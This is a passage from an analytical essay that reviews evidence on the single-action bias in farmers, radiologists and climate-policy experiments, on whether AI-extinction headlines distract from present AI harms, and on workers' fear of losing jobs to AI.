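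The loss of attention need not be permanent. Gregersen and colleagues cite surveys, most from the second half of 2021, in which climate worry reached record levels in several countries, including Norway. By then the pandemic had lasted well over a year, much longer than frightening news usually holds people's attention.

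## Illinois farmers, a green-energy default and whether one precaution replaces the rest

People who worry about a slow hazard may still do too little about it. Weber also warned campaigners that frightened people tend to take one precaution and then stop, which she called the single-action bias. No single measure can prevent climate change, so if she is right, a campaign that succeeds in frightening people might produce only one new habit or law before they stop worrying.

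### What the farmers did

The idea came from surveys of Illinois farmers that Weber worked on with agricultural economists in her first faculty job, according to the Bloomberg article *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think* (2022). In *Perception and expectation of climate change*, Weber (1998) argued that the effects of climate change on agriculture would depend heavily on what farmers perceived and did. She surveyed 48 farmers in east-central Illinois, about half of whom did not believe in global warming.

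Those who were concerned about it tended to respond in one of three ways. Some changed how they farmed, for example by irrigating. Some changed how they sold their crops, for example by using the futures market to fix a price in advance. Others lobbied for government measures such as ethanol taxes. They hardly ever did more than one of these, although several together might have protected them better.

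Weber explains this with the image of an "impending danger flag", which worry raises to signal that something needs doing. Any protective action takes the flag down, whether or not it was the best one available, and the remaining danger then goes unnoticed. Weber suggests that this worked well enough earlier in human evolution, when one action usually dealt with a threat. The explanation requires worry to fall by more than the risk does, because someone whose worry fell only in proportion would still have some reason to act.

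She qualifies the explanation with "presumably", and her later summaries of the survey report no measurements of worry before and after the farmers acted. The Bloomberg article describes a slightly different process, in which finding one method they liked seemed to make farmers less aware of the others, which would be a failure of attention rather than relief from worry. The article also describes farmers saying what they would do or would prefer the government to do. If many of them had only made plans, they had not yet done anything that could relieve their worry.

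Some of the pattern could also arise without any bias, because each action was uncommon. Suppose each of the three kinds of action appeals to one concerned farmer in five, and choosing one has no effect on choosing another. About 49 percent of these farmers would then do something, but only 10 percent would do more than one thing, so nearly four-fifths of those who acted would have stopped at one. Among two dozen concerned farmers, only two or three would do more than one thing on average, which an observer could fairly describe as "hardly ever".

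### Grain stores, irrigation and insurance in Argentina

Hansen and colleagues looked for the same bias in the experiment in which 14 Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after a forecast of dry weather. The farmers also rated how much attention they expected to give four kinds of decision: dividing land among crops, the details of planting maize, pricing the harvest, and everything else. If one action replaced the others, farmers who planned to concentrate on one kind of decision should have planned to neglect the rest. Their ratings showed no such trade-off before or after the forecast.

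Hansen and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have failed to show the bias because it was hypothetical. The farmers rated all four kinds of decision at once and did not carry any of them out, so nothing had happened to relieve their worry. This explanation is reasonable, and a sample of 14 farmers could easily have been too small to show a real effect. But Weber's 2006 and 2010 papers leave out the exercise's result and report only what the team found in questionnaires about real farming practices.

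Between 15 and 27 people answered those questionnaires. Farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (r = −0.52) or to have signed up for crop insurance (r = −0.47).

The irrigation result probably depends on two farms. Only 8 percent of the farmers irrigated, about two people in a group this size, while 74 percent had storage. If 17 of 23 farmers had storage and both irrigators were among the six without it, the correlation would be −0.52, as reported. Even if storage and irrigation were unrelated, both irrigators would be among those six about 6 percent of the time.

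The reported correlation of −0.47 between storage and insurance is difficult to reconcile with the other figures. Hansen and colleagues report that 83 percent of the farmers used crop insurance. If 74 percent of the same group had storage, at least 57 percent must have had both, and the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers could not be lower than about −0.28. The reported correlation must come from different respondents or a differently worded question, or else contain an error.

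All of the farmers had also used futures contracts to price their crops in the most recent season. Most of them therefore had at least two kinds of financial protection, which would be unexpected if they stopped after a single precaution.

### Good reasons to stop at one

Even if the two correlations are sound, they could reflect sensible choices. A farmer who can store grain from a good year and sell it in a bad one has less need of insurance. Money spent on a grain store also can't go toward irrigation. And some farms have no water to irrigate with, whatever their owners feel about the climate.

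Stopping at one precaution can be the best choice. For example, a house might have a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that does $50,000 of damage, for an average loss of $500 a year. Two precautions are available, each costing $200 a year and halving the remaining risk.

| Precautions taken | Average flood loss per year | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $0 | $500 |
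| Either one | $250 | $200 | $450 |
| Both | $125 | $400 | $525 |

An owner who minimizes the total will buy only one of the two precautions. Either precaution will do, so different owners might choose differently, as Weber observed among the farmers. A more risk-averse owner might want both, but stopping at one is not evidence of a mistake.

To show that relief from worry is what stops people, researchers would need an experiment in which these other reasons don't apply. For example, participants in a game might own a house that can flood through either of two doors, with separate damage from each. The experiment would need several features:

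- Researchers choose at random who seals the first door, so that cautious and careless people are equally common in both groups.
- They refund the cost of the first seal, so everyone has the same amount left to spend.
- Sealing the first door does nothing to the risk at the second, so the second seal is worth the same to everybody.
- Participants rate their worry before and after the first step, and then decide whether to buy the second seal.

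If Weber is right, people who had sealed one door would be less worried about the house and less willing to pay to seal the other. Researchers could seal the first door for another group to test whether the relief comes from acting or just from being safer. They could also revive the worry of some people who had acted, without telling them anything new about the odds, to test whether reduced worry is what makes people less willing to pay. If those people then bought the second seal, that would strongly support Weber's explanation.

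### Radiologists who miss a second lesion

As a medical example, Weber cites a 1991 paper on X-rays by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues for the claim that radiologists often stop looking after they find one lesion, and so miss others. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", and it could be dangerous if the first lesion is harmless and the missed one is a cancer.

Many experiments have found that people are more likely to miss an abnormality when the same image contains another. It is less clear whether they miss it because they stop looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review, states that Berbaum's own group showed this explanation to be wrong. In what appears to be the experiment Weber cited, the researchers added an artificial nodule to half of a set of chest X-rays that already contained an abnormality. Radiologists missed the original abnormality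 more often when the nodule was there, but spent about as long on each X-ray.

Other possible explanations are that finding one kind of abnormality prepares the eye for more of the same kind, or that thinking about the first finding uses up mental resources needed to spot another. According to a later summary, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) reviewed decades of this research in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* and found substantial support for both explanations, but only mixed support for early stopping. Some of the effects may be statistical artifacts. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual way of calculating them is biased. When they corrected for the bias in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

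The newest evidence is more favorable to Weber's reading. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 members of the public, and then a smaller group of radiologists, to find them. Both groups were more likely to miss a hard-to-see face when the picture also contained an easy one. People also tended to stop early after finding the easy face, and those who stopped earliest showed the largest increase in misses.

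Stopping early made some sense in this task, though. Each person had an average of about 30 seconds per picture. A hard face appeared in a third of the 36 pictures that had an easy face and in half of the 24 that didn't. Someone who had found an easy face therefore had less reason to keep looking than someone who had found nothing. Participants didn't know these figures, but they could have picked up the pattern as they went.

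Even if radiologists do stop searching early, this would only weakly support Weber's explanation. They are looking for signs of illness in someone else, often under time pressure, and may stop because they have determined whether the patient is ill. None of these experiments measured whether finding a lesion made anyone less worried.

### A small measure that lowers support for a large one

The single-action bias might affect voters as well as farmers. The Bloomberg article suggests that Americans could see the Inflation Reduction Act, the large 2022 climate law, as enough action on climate change, but it offers no evidence that they did.

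In 2019, three researchers tested a version of this idea in six experiments on whether a minor climate policy would reduce support for a stronger one. The minor policy was a green-energy default, under which electricity companies enroll households in a renewable plan unless they opt out. The stronger one was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but in different orders.

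| Participants | Supported the tax when it was the only option or came first | Supported the tax when the default was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online, in a repeat of the first test | 72% | 63% |
| 402 people online, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 409 people online, asked about one policy at a time | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

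Adding the green-energy default lowered support for the carbon tax even though participants could have both. The drop in the second row could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is consistent. A default that enrolled workers in a pension plan had no such effect, leaving support for the tax at 44 percent, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once.

The researchers considered the single-action bias as an explanation and found evidence against it. If approving any one policy made people feel they had done enough, approving the tax first should have reduced support for the default, but about 86 percent supported the default whichever policy came first. This result conflicts with Weber's statement that people tend to stop after their first action, whatever it is, although a default is such a small burden that people may have seen no reason to refuse it.

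The last experiment tested whether people's beliefs about the default affected their support for the tax. When participants considered the tax first, 70 percent supported it, compared with 60 percent when they considered the default first. Another group also considered the default first, but read that it would have only a small effect because most carbon emissions come from other sources. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax. The explanation hardly changed support for the default, which was 79 percent among those who read it and 82 percent among those who did not.

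Participants in the first experiment had rated the two policies about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The explanation lowered the default's average effectiveness rating from 3.1 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. People seem to have preferred the default partly because they overestimated its effectiveness and partly because it spared them a painful tax. Information about the default might also have made them worry about the climate again, but the researchers did not measure worry. They did show that a plain factual statement can undo the effect, which would be surprising if the effect came from a feeling that statistics barely influence.

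These decisions were imaginary, so participants had not taken any action themselves. Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* also reports responses to messages rather than to people's own actions. People who saw material only about personal behavior became less willing to commit to voting or demonstrating for the climate. It may have drawn their attention away from politics or suggested that personal changes were enough.

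### When one action leads to another

Researchers who study environmental behavior call the effect of one action on another "spillover". Spillover is negative when the first action makes the second less likely, as the single-action bias predicts, and positive when it makes the second more likely. For example, a person who starts recycling might feel entitled to drive more, or might come to see themselves as someone who cares about the environment and drive less.

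Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, combined experiments that encouraged one environmental action and then measured another. Encouraging the first action slightly increased people's intentions to take a second, with a standardized effect of 0.17. The effect on what people actually did was −0.03, and the effect on their support for environmental policies was −0.01. An effect of −0.03 means that a randomly chosen person who was encouraged would do more than one who was not about 49 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

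Positive spillover was most likely when the two actions were similar and when the encouragement appealed to people's own values or interest rather than to rewards. An average near zero could therefore combine increases in some situations with decreases in others. But if people generally stopped after one action, the average should be clearly negative.

Surveys also show that people or households that take one environmental action are slightly more likely to take others, with an average correlation of 0.16 across 26 studies. Committed environmentalists probably take more of all these actions, which could hide a tendency for each action to discourage the next.

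Cutting emissions or recycling mainly benefits other people, whereas the farmers were protecting themselves, so flood precautions are a closer comparison. In *One and done?*, Noll, Filatova and Need (2022) asked 4,688 people in flood-prone parts of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands which of eight changes to their homes they had already made and which they intended to make. The changes included strengthening the foundations and raising the electricity meter.

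Households that had already made changes were more likely to intend another. Each earlier change raised the odds by 30 to 100 percent, depending on the further change being considered. People who planned one change were also more likely to plan others. People who worried more about floods intended to make more changes (a correlation of 0.33), so their worry did not lead them to settle on a single plan.

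This is evidence against the bias, but the statistical models compared households with the same level of worry. If strengthening the foundations made a family less worried, and so less inclined to do anything else, the models would have removed that effect. They also held the household's other plans constant, and without that adjustment earlier changes made little difference.

Households that had made more changes intended to make slightly fewer additional ones (simple correlation −0.12). This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can intend to do what they have already done. Noll and colleagues also note that earlier research found that people judged floods less threatening after taking precautions. That fits the idea that action brings relief, but people whose homes are better protected also have good reason to feel safer.

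People may also plan several changes at once because one large building job is cheaper than several small ones. Since the survey asked about intentions, some respondents may have planned many changes and stopped after the first. Researchers could find out by following the same households for several years and asking about their worry before and after each change.

People sometimes take one precaution when several would be better, and a cheap policy can weaken support for an effective one. However, the evidence for a general tendency is thin. It consists of a small survey and two doubtful correlations, while larger studies find little negative spillover on average. The explanation that action relieves worry is essentially untested. None of the studies described here tested whether the bias affects people's responses to AI.

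## Headlines about AI extinction and whether they crowd out present harms

Some critics of the AI industry believe that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This argument assumes that people have a finite pool of attention, so attention to one danger from AI leaves less for another. If it is right, dramatic predictions could be one reason people overlook slow AI harms.

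### The argument from limited attention

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, disagreed. Three of the four worked at universities in Montreal, and the other was a vice president at Google. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

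1. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money is limited.
2. Attention is limited too. People take cues from each other about what deserves it, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects.
3. Extinction would be so terrible that it may attract more attention than its probability justifies.
4. Making it a global priority will therefore take attention and money from present problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and effects on workers.

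The argument depends on extinction being unlikely, since few people would object if a probable and close danger drew attention away from present harms. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little to prevent. They don't want all research on extinction to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue AI gets policymakers interested in AI safety.

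They also write that prioritizing extinction may make it harder to reduce known risks, but that "the converse is not true." If attention is limited, though, attention to bias must also leave less for extinction. Their claim makes sense only if work on present harms also protects against extinction, as they believe it does. For example, people who learn to resist scammers using AI might be harder for a superintelligent AI to manipulate. But if the same work can reduce both risks, they compete less than the argument implies.

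Some measures do conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing AI models openly might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

Critics still argue that headlines about AI extinction crowd out present harms. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that a constant focus on such scenarios had made the situation worse. Similar complaints appeared within a week in Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

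### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about extinction from AI distract the public from the harms AI causes now. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

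Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

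Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely AI was to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact. Even people who had just read about extinction were more concerned about present harms.

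The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that were still significant at the 5 percent level after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability, existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
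| Capability, present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures in the last four rows are positive, whereas most would be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms.

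The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). It deserves some weight, because the third experiment's result of +0.11 differs from it by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, so the two countries may differ. People who have just read about the end of humanity may also rate misinformation as minor by comparison, just as smog may have seemed milder next to a deadly virus. A lower rating would then not show that they had stopped paying attention to misinformation.

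The third experiment was large enough to make a big distraction effect unlikely. The 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from its p-values, exclude a drop of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for any of the ratings of present harms.

The small increases are closer to what affect generalization predicts, since a frightening story about AI might make people think worse of it in general. But the capability question also covered what AI could do. Headlines about an AI powerful enough to end humanity might persuade readers that it could take their jobs, even if they became no more afraid.

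### Ratings, worry and attention

The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, announced the results under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* and quoted Gilardi as saying that people were "much more worried" about present risks. But the three ratings measure judgments about AI, and worry can vary independently of judgments, as it did in Weber and Hsee's study of risky investments. Hoes and Gilardi collected other measures, including feelings toward AI and whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the three ratings.

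A bigger problem is that the survey doesn't measure attention, which is what the distraction argument is about. Asking people to rate the danger of biased algorithms makes them think about the subject that extinction headlines supposedly make them forget. The headlines could therefore reduce attention to present harms while leaving survey answers almost unchanged, as the pandemic did with climate change.

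The exposure was also brief, since five headlines are very little compared with months of news. By February 2024, many people in the control group had probably seen extinction headlines already, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing a few more.

The limit of the rating scale might also have hidden some changes. People who already gave present harms the highest score could not raise it, and if their concern was stronger than the scale could express, it might have fallen without changing their answer. Most participants probably didn't start at the highest score, since average ratings of present harms rose in the first experiment.

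Polls can give a rough idea of opinion after years of coverage. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on another survey, in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change.

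Fear of extinction has not replaced every other fear about AI, but these polls can't show how worried people would have been about present harms if they had heard less about extinction.

No one seems to have directly replicated the headline experiments yet. The closest follow-up, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked the audience at a Harvard book talk how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much priority they gave to preventing one. Their answers do not show whether they came to care less about other harms.

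### Newsrooms, legislators and researchers

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to news agendas, funding and regulation, which also worried Richards and colleagues. One limit is that the extinction headlines in the experiments didn't replace anything, because the control group read nothing. But when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about bias, readers don't see the story about bias.

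Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to find and classify the negative effects of AI described in English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned such effects, 50.6 percent described harm to society, such as job losses or political manipulation, and 32.9 percent described legal or rights problems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that news coverage emphasizes tangible harms to society more than academic research does.

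These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news over the whole period, but they are approximate. The language model put about 15 percent of a checked sample in a plainly wrong category, and paywalls and missing pages kept Allaham and colleagues from reading almost three-quarters of the articles they selected. They also gave a front-page story and a short item equal weight, and their totals don't show whether coverage of other harms fell when talk of extinction surged in 2023.

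The strongest argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms concerns international politics. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that speculative catastrophes dominated the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and a similar G7 process. They describe a "visibility gap" between those discussions and the harms researchers had already documented, many of which fall hardest on marginalized groups.

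Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. They break the distraction argument into claims about investors, technology executives, companies and politicians, and find little evidence for most of these claims. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction both grew after 2022, but ChatGPT could have caused both increases.

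The evidence on politicians comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. These examples show that governments could deal with present harms while people were talking about extinction, but not that governments did as much as they otherwise would have. California's legislators had spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what else they would have done with that time.

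Swoboda and colleagues also argue that concern about extinction and concern about present harms can reinforce each other. AI might cause a catastrophe in many ways, so people who take the possibility seriously may examine a wider range of problems, and rules against present harms may make a catastrophe less likely. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organizations that work on it held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. They accept that there are some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

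People who spend much of their time thinking about extinction provide another test. *From paperclips to bombs* analyzes 884 posts from LessWrong, a forum where members have discussed the dangers of superintelligent AI for more than a decade. It compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after, using software to sort posts into "abstract" risks, such as an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, and "tangible" ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. After the release, discussion shifted toward tangible risks. Most posters wrote about both kinds, so the shift did not come from the forum splitting into rival camps.

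The forum's members are not typical of the public, and the software's categories were checked by hand on only 40 posts. The "tangible" category also centers on misuse, such as helping someone build a bomb, which usually involves an identifiable event and a culprit, so it provides little evidence about whether the forum paid attention to harms that build up through ordinary use.

Professional researchers don't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which they were far more engaged with AI's near- and medium-term effects on society than with existential risk.

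### Familiar harms and slow ones

The present harms in the headline experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses. These can all build up gradually, but years of news coverage have made them familiar, and most participants probably already had opinions about them. Many people may have no opinion about a gradual loss of skill or a growing dependence on chatbots, and they can't worry about either until they notice it or hear of it. The experiments don't show whether extinction stories make people less likely to notice or hear of such harms.

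A lack of events to report probably limits news coverage of slow harms more than extinction stories do. In the sample of articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, the category closest to these harms was "cognitive risks", which includes overreliance on AI and damage to mental health. It appeared in 14.2 percent of the articles, about twice as many as existential risk. If every article that mentioned existential risk had been replaced with one about cognitive risks, that share would have risen only to about 21 percent.

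Li and colleagues could still be right to worry that vivid catastrophes lead people to overlook accumulative harms, but for a different reason. Someone who thinks of AI risk as a sudden disaster might not recognize a slow harm as an AI risk. Researchers could test this by showing people extinction headlines and then asking them to list the dangers of AI without giving them any examples.

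## Fear of losing work to AI, from forecasts and from using the tools

Losing work to AI is only partly a gradual hazard. AI may take over tasks one at a time at thousands of employers, so that the total loss shows up only in employment statistics. But for each person who loses a job, the loss is a single event. Weber's argument implies that people who have not yet lost work to AI would be fairly calm about it, whatever forecasts they have read.

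### Forecasts with a year attached

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date. Participants then guessed when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

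Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, although the 2026 forecast should have caused the most worry if, as Loewenstein and colleagues argued, a threat is more frightening when it is close. The university's article also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result. But according to the abstract of the journal paper, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, though the three forecasts taken together did. The forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

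The 2060 result does not show that distant forecasts are scarier than near ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between a group given a forecast and the group given none. A smaller effect, the same for all three dates, could easily have been significant in one group but not in the other two. Combining the forecast groups makes a small effect easier to detect, which may be why the combined result was clearer.

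Menon and Zhang suggest that the difference, if it is real, arose because people found 2060 more believable. Someone who read in 2024 that AI would replace nurses within two years could dismiss it. Self-interest is a poor explanation, since a worker who was 40 in 2024 would be 76 in 2060. Whether or not the difference is real, the year had little effect, much as the amount people would pay to avoid an imagined electric shock barely depended on its probability. People may have been reacting to the idea of losing work, which was the same in every version.

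Forecasts about a person's own occupation seem to have more effect. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 Americans who were working or looking for work how likely they were to lose a job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Golin and Rauh then showed some of them the average guess of workers in their own occupation from a 2020 survey, a figure that measured those workers' fears rather than what would happen. Some participants read that the figure came from economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs.

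People whose figure was at least 50 points higher than their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher than they otherwise would have, and a basic income about twice as large. They were also more likely to say they would join a union. But the figures had no significant effect on plans to retrain or change occupation. This would have been easy to miss without the experiment, because people who feared automation more were also more likely to plan to retrain. The bad news seems to have made people want protection from the state or a union more than it made them want to protect themselves.

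Golin and Rauh cite a study by Ladreit that may explain why Menon and Zhang's forecasts had so little effect. In Ladreit's study, information about the whole economy changed how people saw the risk to workers in general but not to their own occupation. However, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes earlier studies by Zhang in which even job-specific information changed people's beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted. The evidence is therefore mixed even for forecasts about a person's own job.

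A demonstration may affect people more than a number does. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A video is still a description, but it gives people the kind of concrete image that Epstein associated with experiential processing.

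### Workers who use AI more report more fear

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years.

| Group | Average chance of losing the job to AI within two years |
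|---|---|
| All workers | 20% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 25% |
| Workers who don't | 18% |
| Workers in more exposed occupations | 21% |
| Workers in less exposed occupations | 16% |

An occupation is "exposed" here if language models could speed up many of its tasks, according to a measure other researchers built from job descriptions. Hartley and colleagues asked only AI users about job loss until March 2026, when they began asking everyone, so the gap between users and non-users may partly reflect when people answered.

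A 20 percent chance of losing a job to AI within two years is high. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason in the next twelve months at 13 percent on average, which comes to about 24 percent over two years if the risk stays the same. That is only a little more than the figure for AI alone. A risk of 20 percent every two years would also add up to 67 percent over ten years, far more than the 35 percent that Golin and Rauh's participants gave for all forms of automation. Fear may have grown since their study, but people may also give much the same percentage whether the question covers two years or ten.

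Workers who had heard of generative AI but didn't use it in their jobs put the risk at 18 percent on average. But 53 percent of them put it below 5 percent, so the rest must have averaged about 35 percent. The typical non-user is therefore not very worried, but a large minority is. Users were less often sure they were safe, with 40 percent putting the risk below 5 percent and 10 percent putting it above 50 percent.

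Among users, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the perceived chance of losing their job. The association held within broad groups of occupations and among people of similar age, sex, race and education. It is estimated fairly precisely (95 percent confidence interval about 2.5 to 3.9 points) but is modest. Half of users spent five hours a week or less with AI. By this estimate, five hours would account for only 1.6 points of the seven-point gap between users and non-users, so much of the gap probably has another cause.

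Hartley and colleagues suggest that using AI teaches workers how well it could do their jobs. They split users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared how each used AI. The more fearful half were more likely to use it for technology design (18.9 against 12.9 percent) and programming (16.9 against 12.8 percent), while the less fearful half were more likely to use it for writing (48.5 against 33.9 percent). On this account, someone who gets help with an email sees AI as a useful assistant, but a programmer who watches it write a working program sees it do the central task of the job.

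This would be an important change to Weber's argument, because Weber expected people to learn fear from harm they had suffered. Here they would learn it from contact with the cause, long before any harm. A translator can watch AI translate, whereas people can't directly observe carbon dioxide warming the planet.

The evidence from tasks is weaker than it looks, though. Hartley and colleagues did not ask which tasks were central to each person's work, as writing is to a journalist's. The more fearful half also used AI more often for speaking and equipment maintenance, where it is less obvious that a chatbot could replace anyone. And the survey listed 35 tasks, so some differences would have appeared by chance.

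### Whether use causes the fear

Fear could also be the cause of longer hours using AI, since a worker who is afraid of falling behind might spend more time learning to use it. Or employers could cause both. Hartley and colleagues note that companies increasingly consider employees' adoption of AI in performance reviews, and that some workers suspect they are training their replacements. Large companies including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have cited AI as a reason for layoffs. Someone at such a company might use AI for many hours because a manager insists on it, and fear losing their job because colleagues have just lost theirs.

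When Hartley and colleagues study employment, they avoid relying on actual AI use, because companies in trouble may push their staff to use AI more. The same objection applies to their results on fear. Their comparisons within groups of occupations don't remove it, since two programmers can work for very different employers.

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding at random who uses AI. Haslberger and colleagues did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

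Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid that technology, or someone better at using it, would replace them. They became more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want government limits on its use. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted more fear and more negative attitudes toward AI. Their only correct prediction was that users would favor more generous social policies. Because users were no more worried for themselves, the researchers suggest that users were thinking of other people who might lose out. The researchers had not registered this explanation in advance.

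This is better evidence about cause than the American survey, but it covers only half an hour with the ChatGPT of 2023, which is little compared with months of daily work with the much more capable models of 2026. The tasks also involved writing and reading, and in the American data the less fearful workers used AI more for writing. Both results could be right if AI reassures people when it helps with a chore and frightens them when it does the main part of their job. To test this, researchers could choose programmers at random to use a current AI model for several months and ask them regularly about their fear of losing work.

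Comparisons between age groups don't settle whether familiarity with AI raises or lowers fear of losing work. CBS News (2026) found in May that most Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce jobs, but that younger people were somewhat less likely to, perhaps because they knew the technology better. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs and that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. Either pattern could be used to support a theory about familiarity. Haslberger and colleagues also cite international survey data in which workers who more often used computers and similar technology felt slightly less at risk from automation, the reverse of what Hartley and colleagues found for AI.

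### An algorithm as an employer

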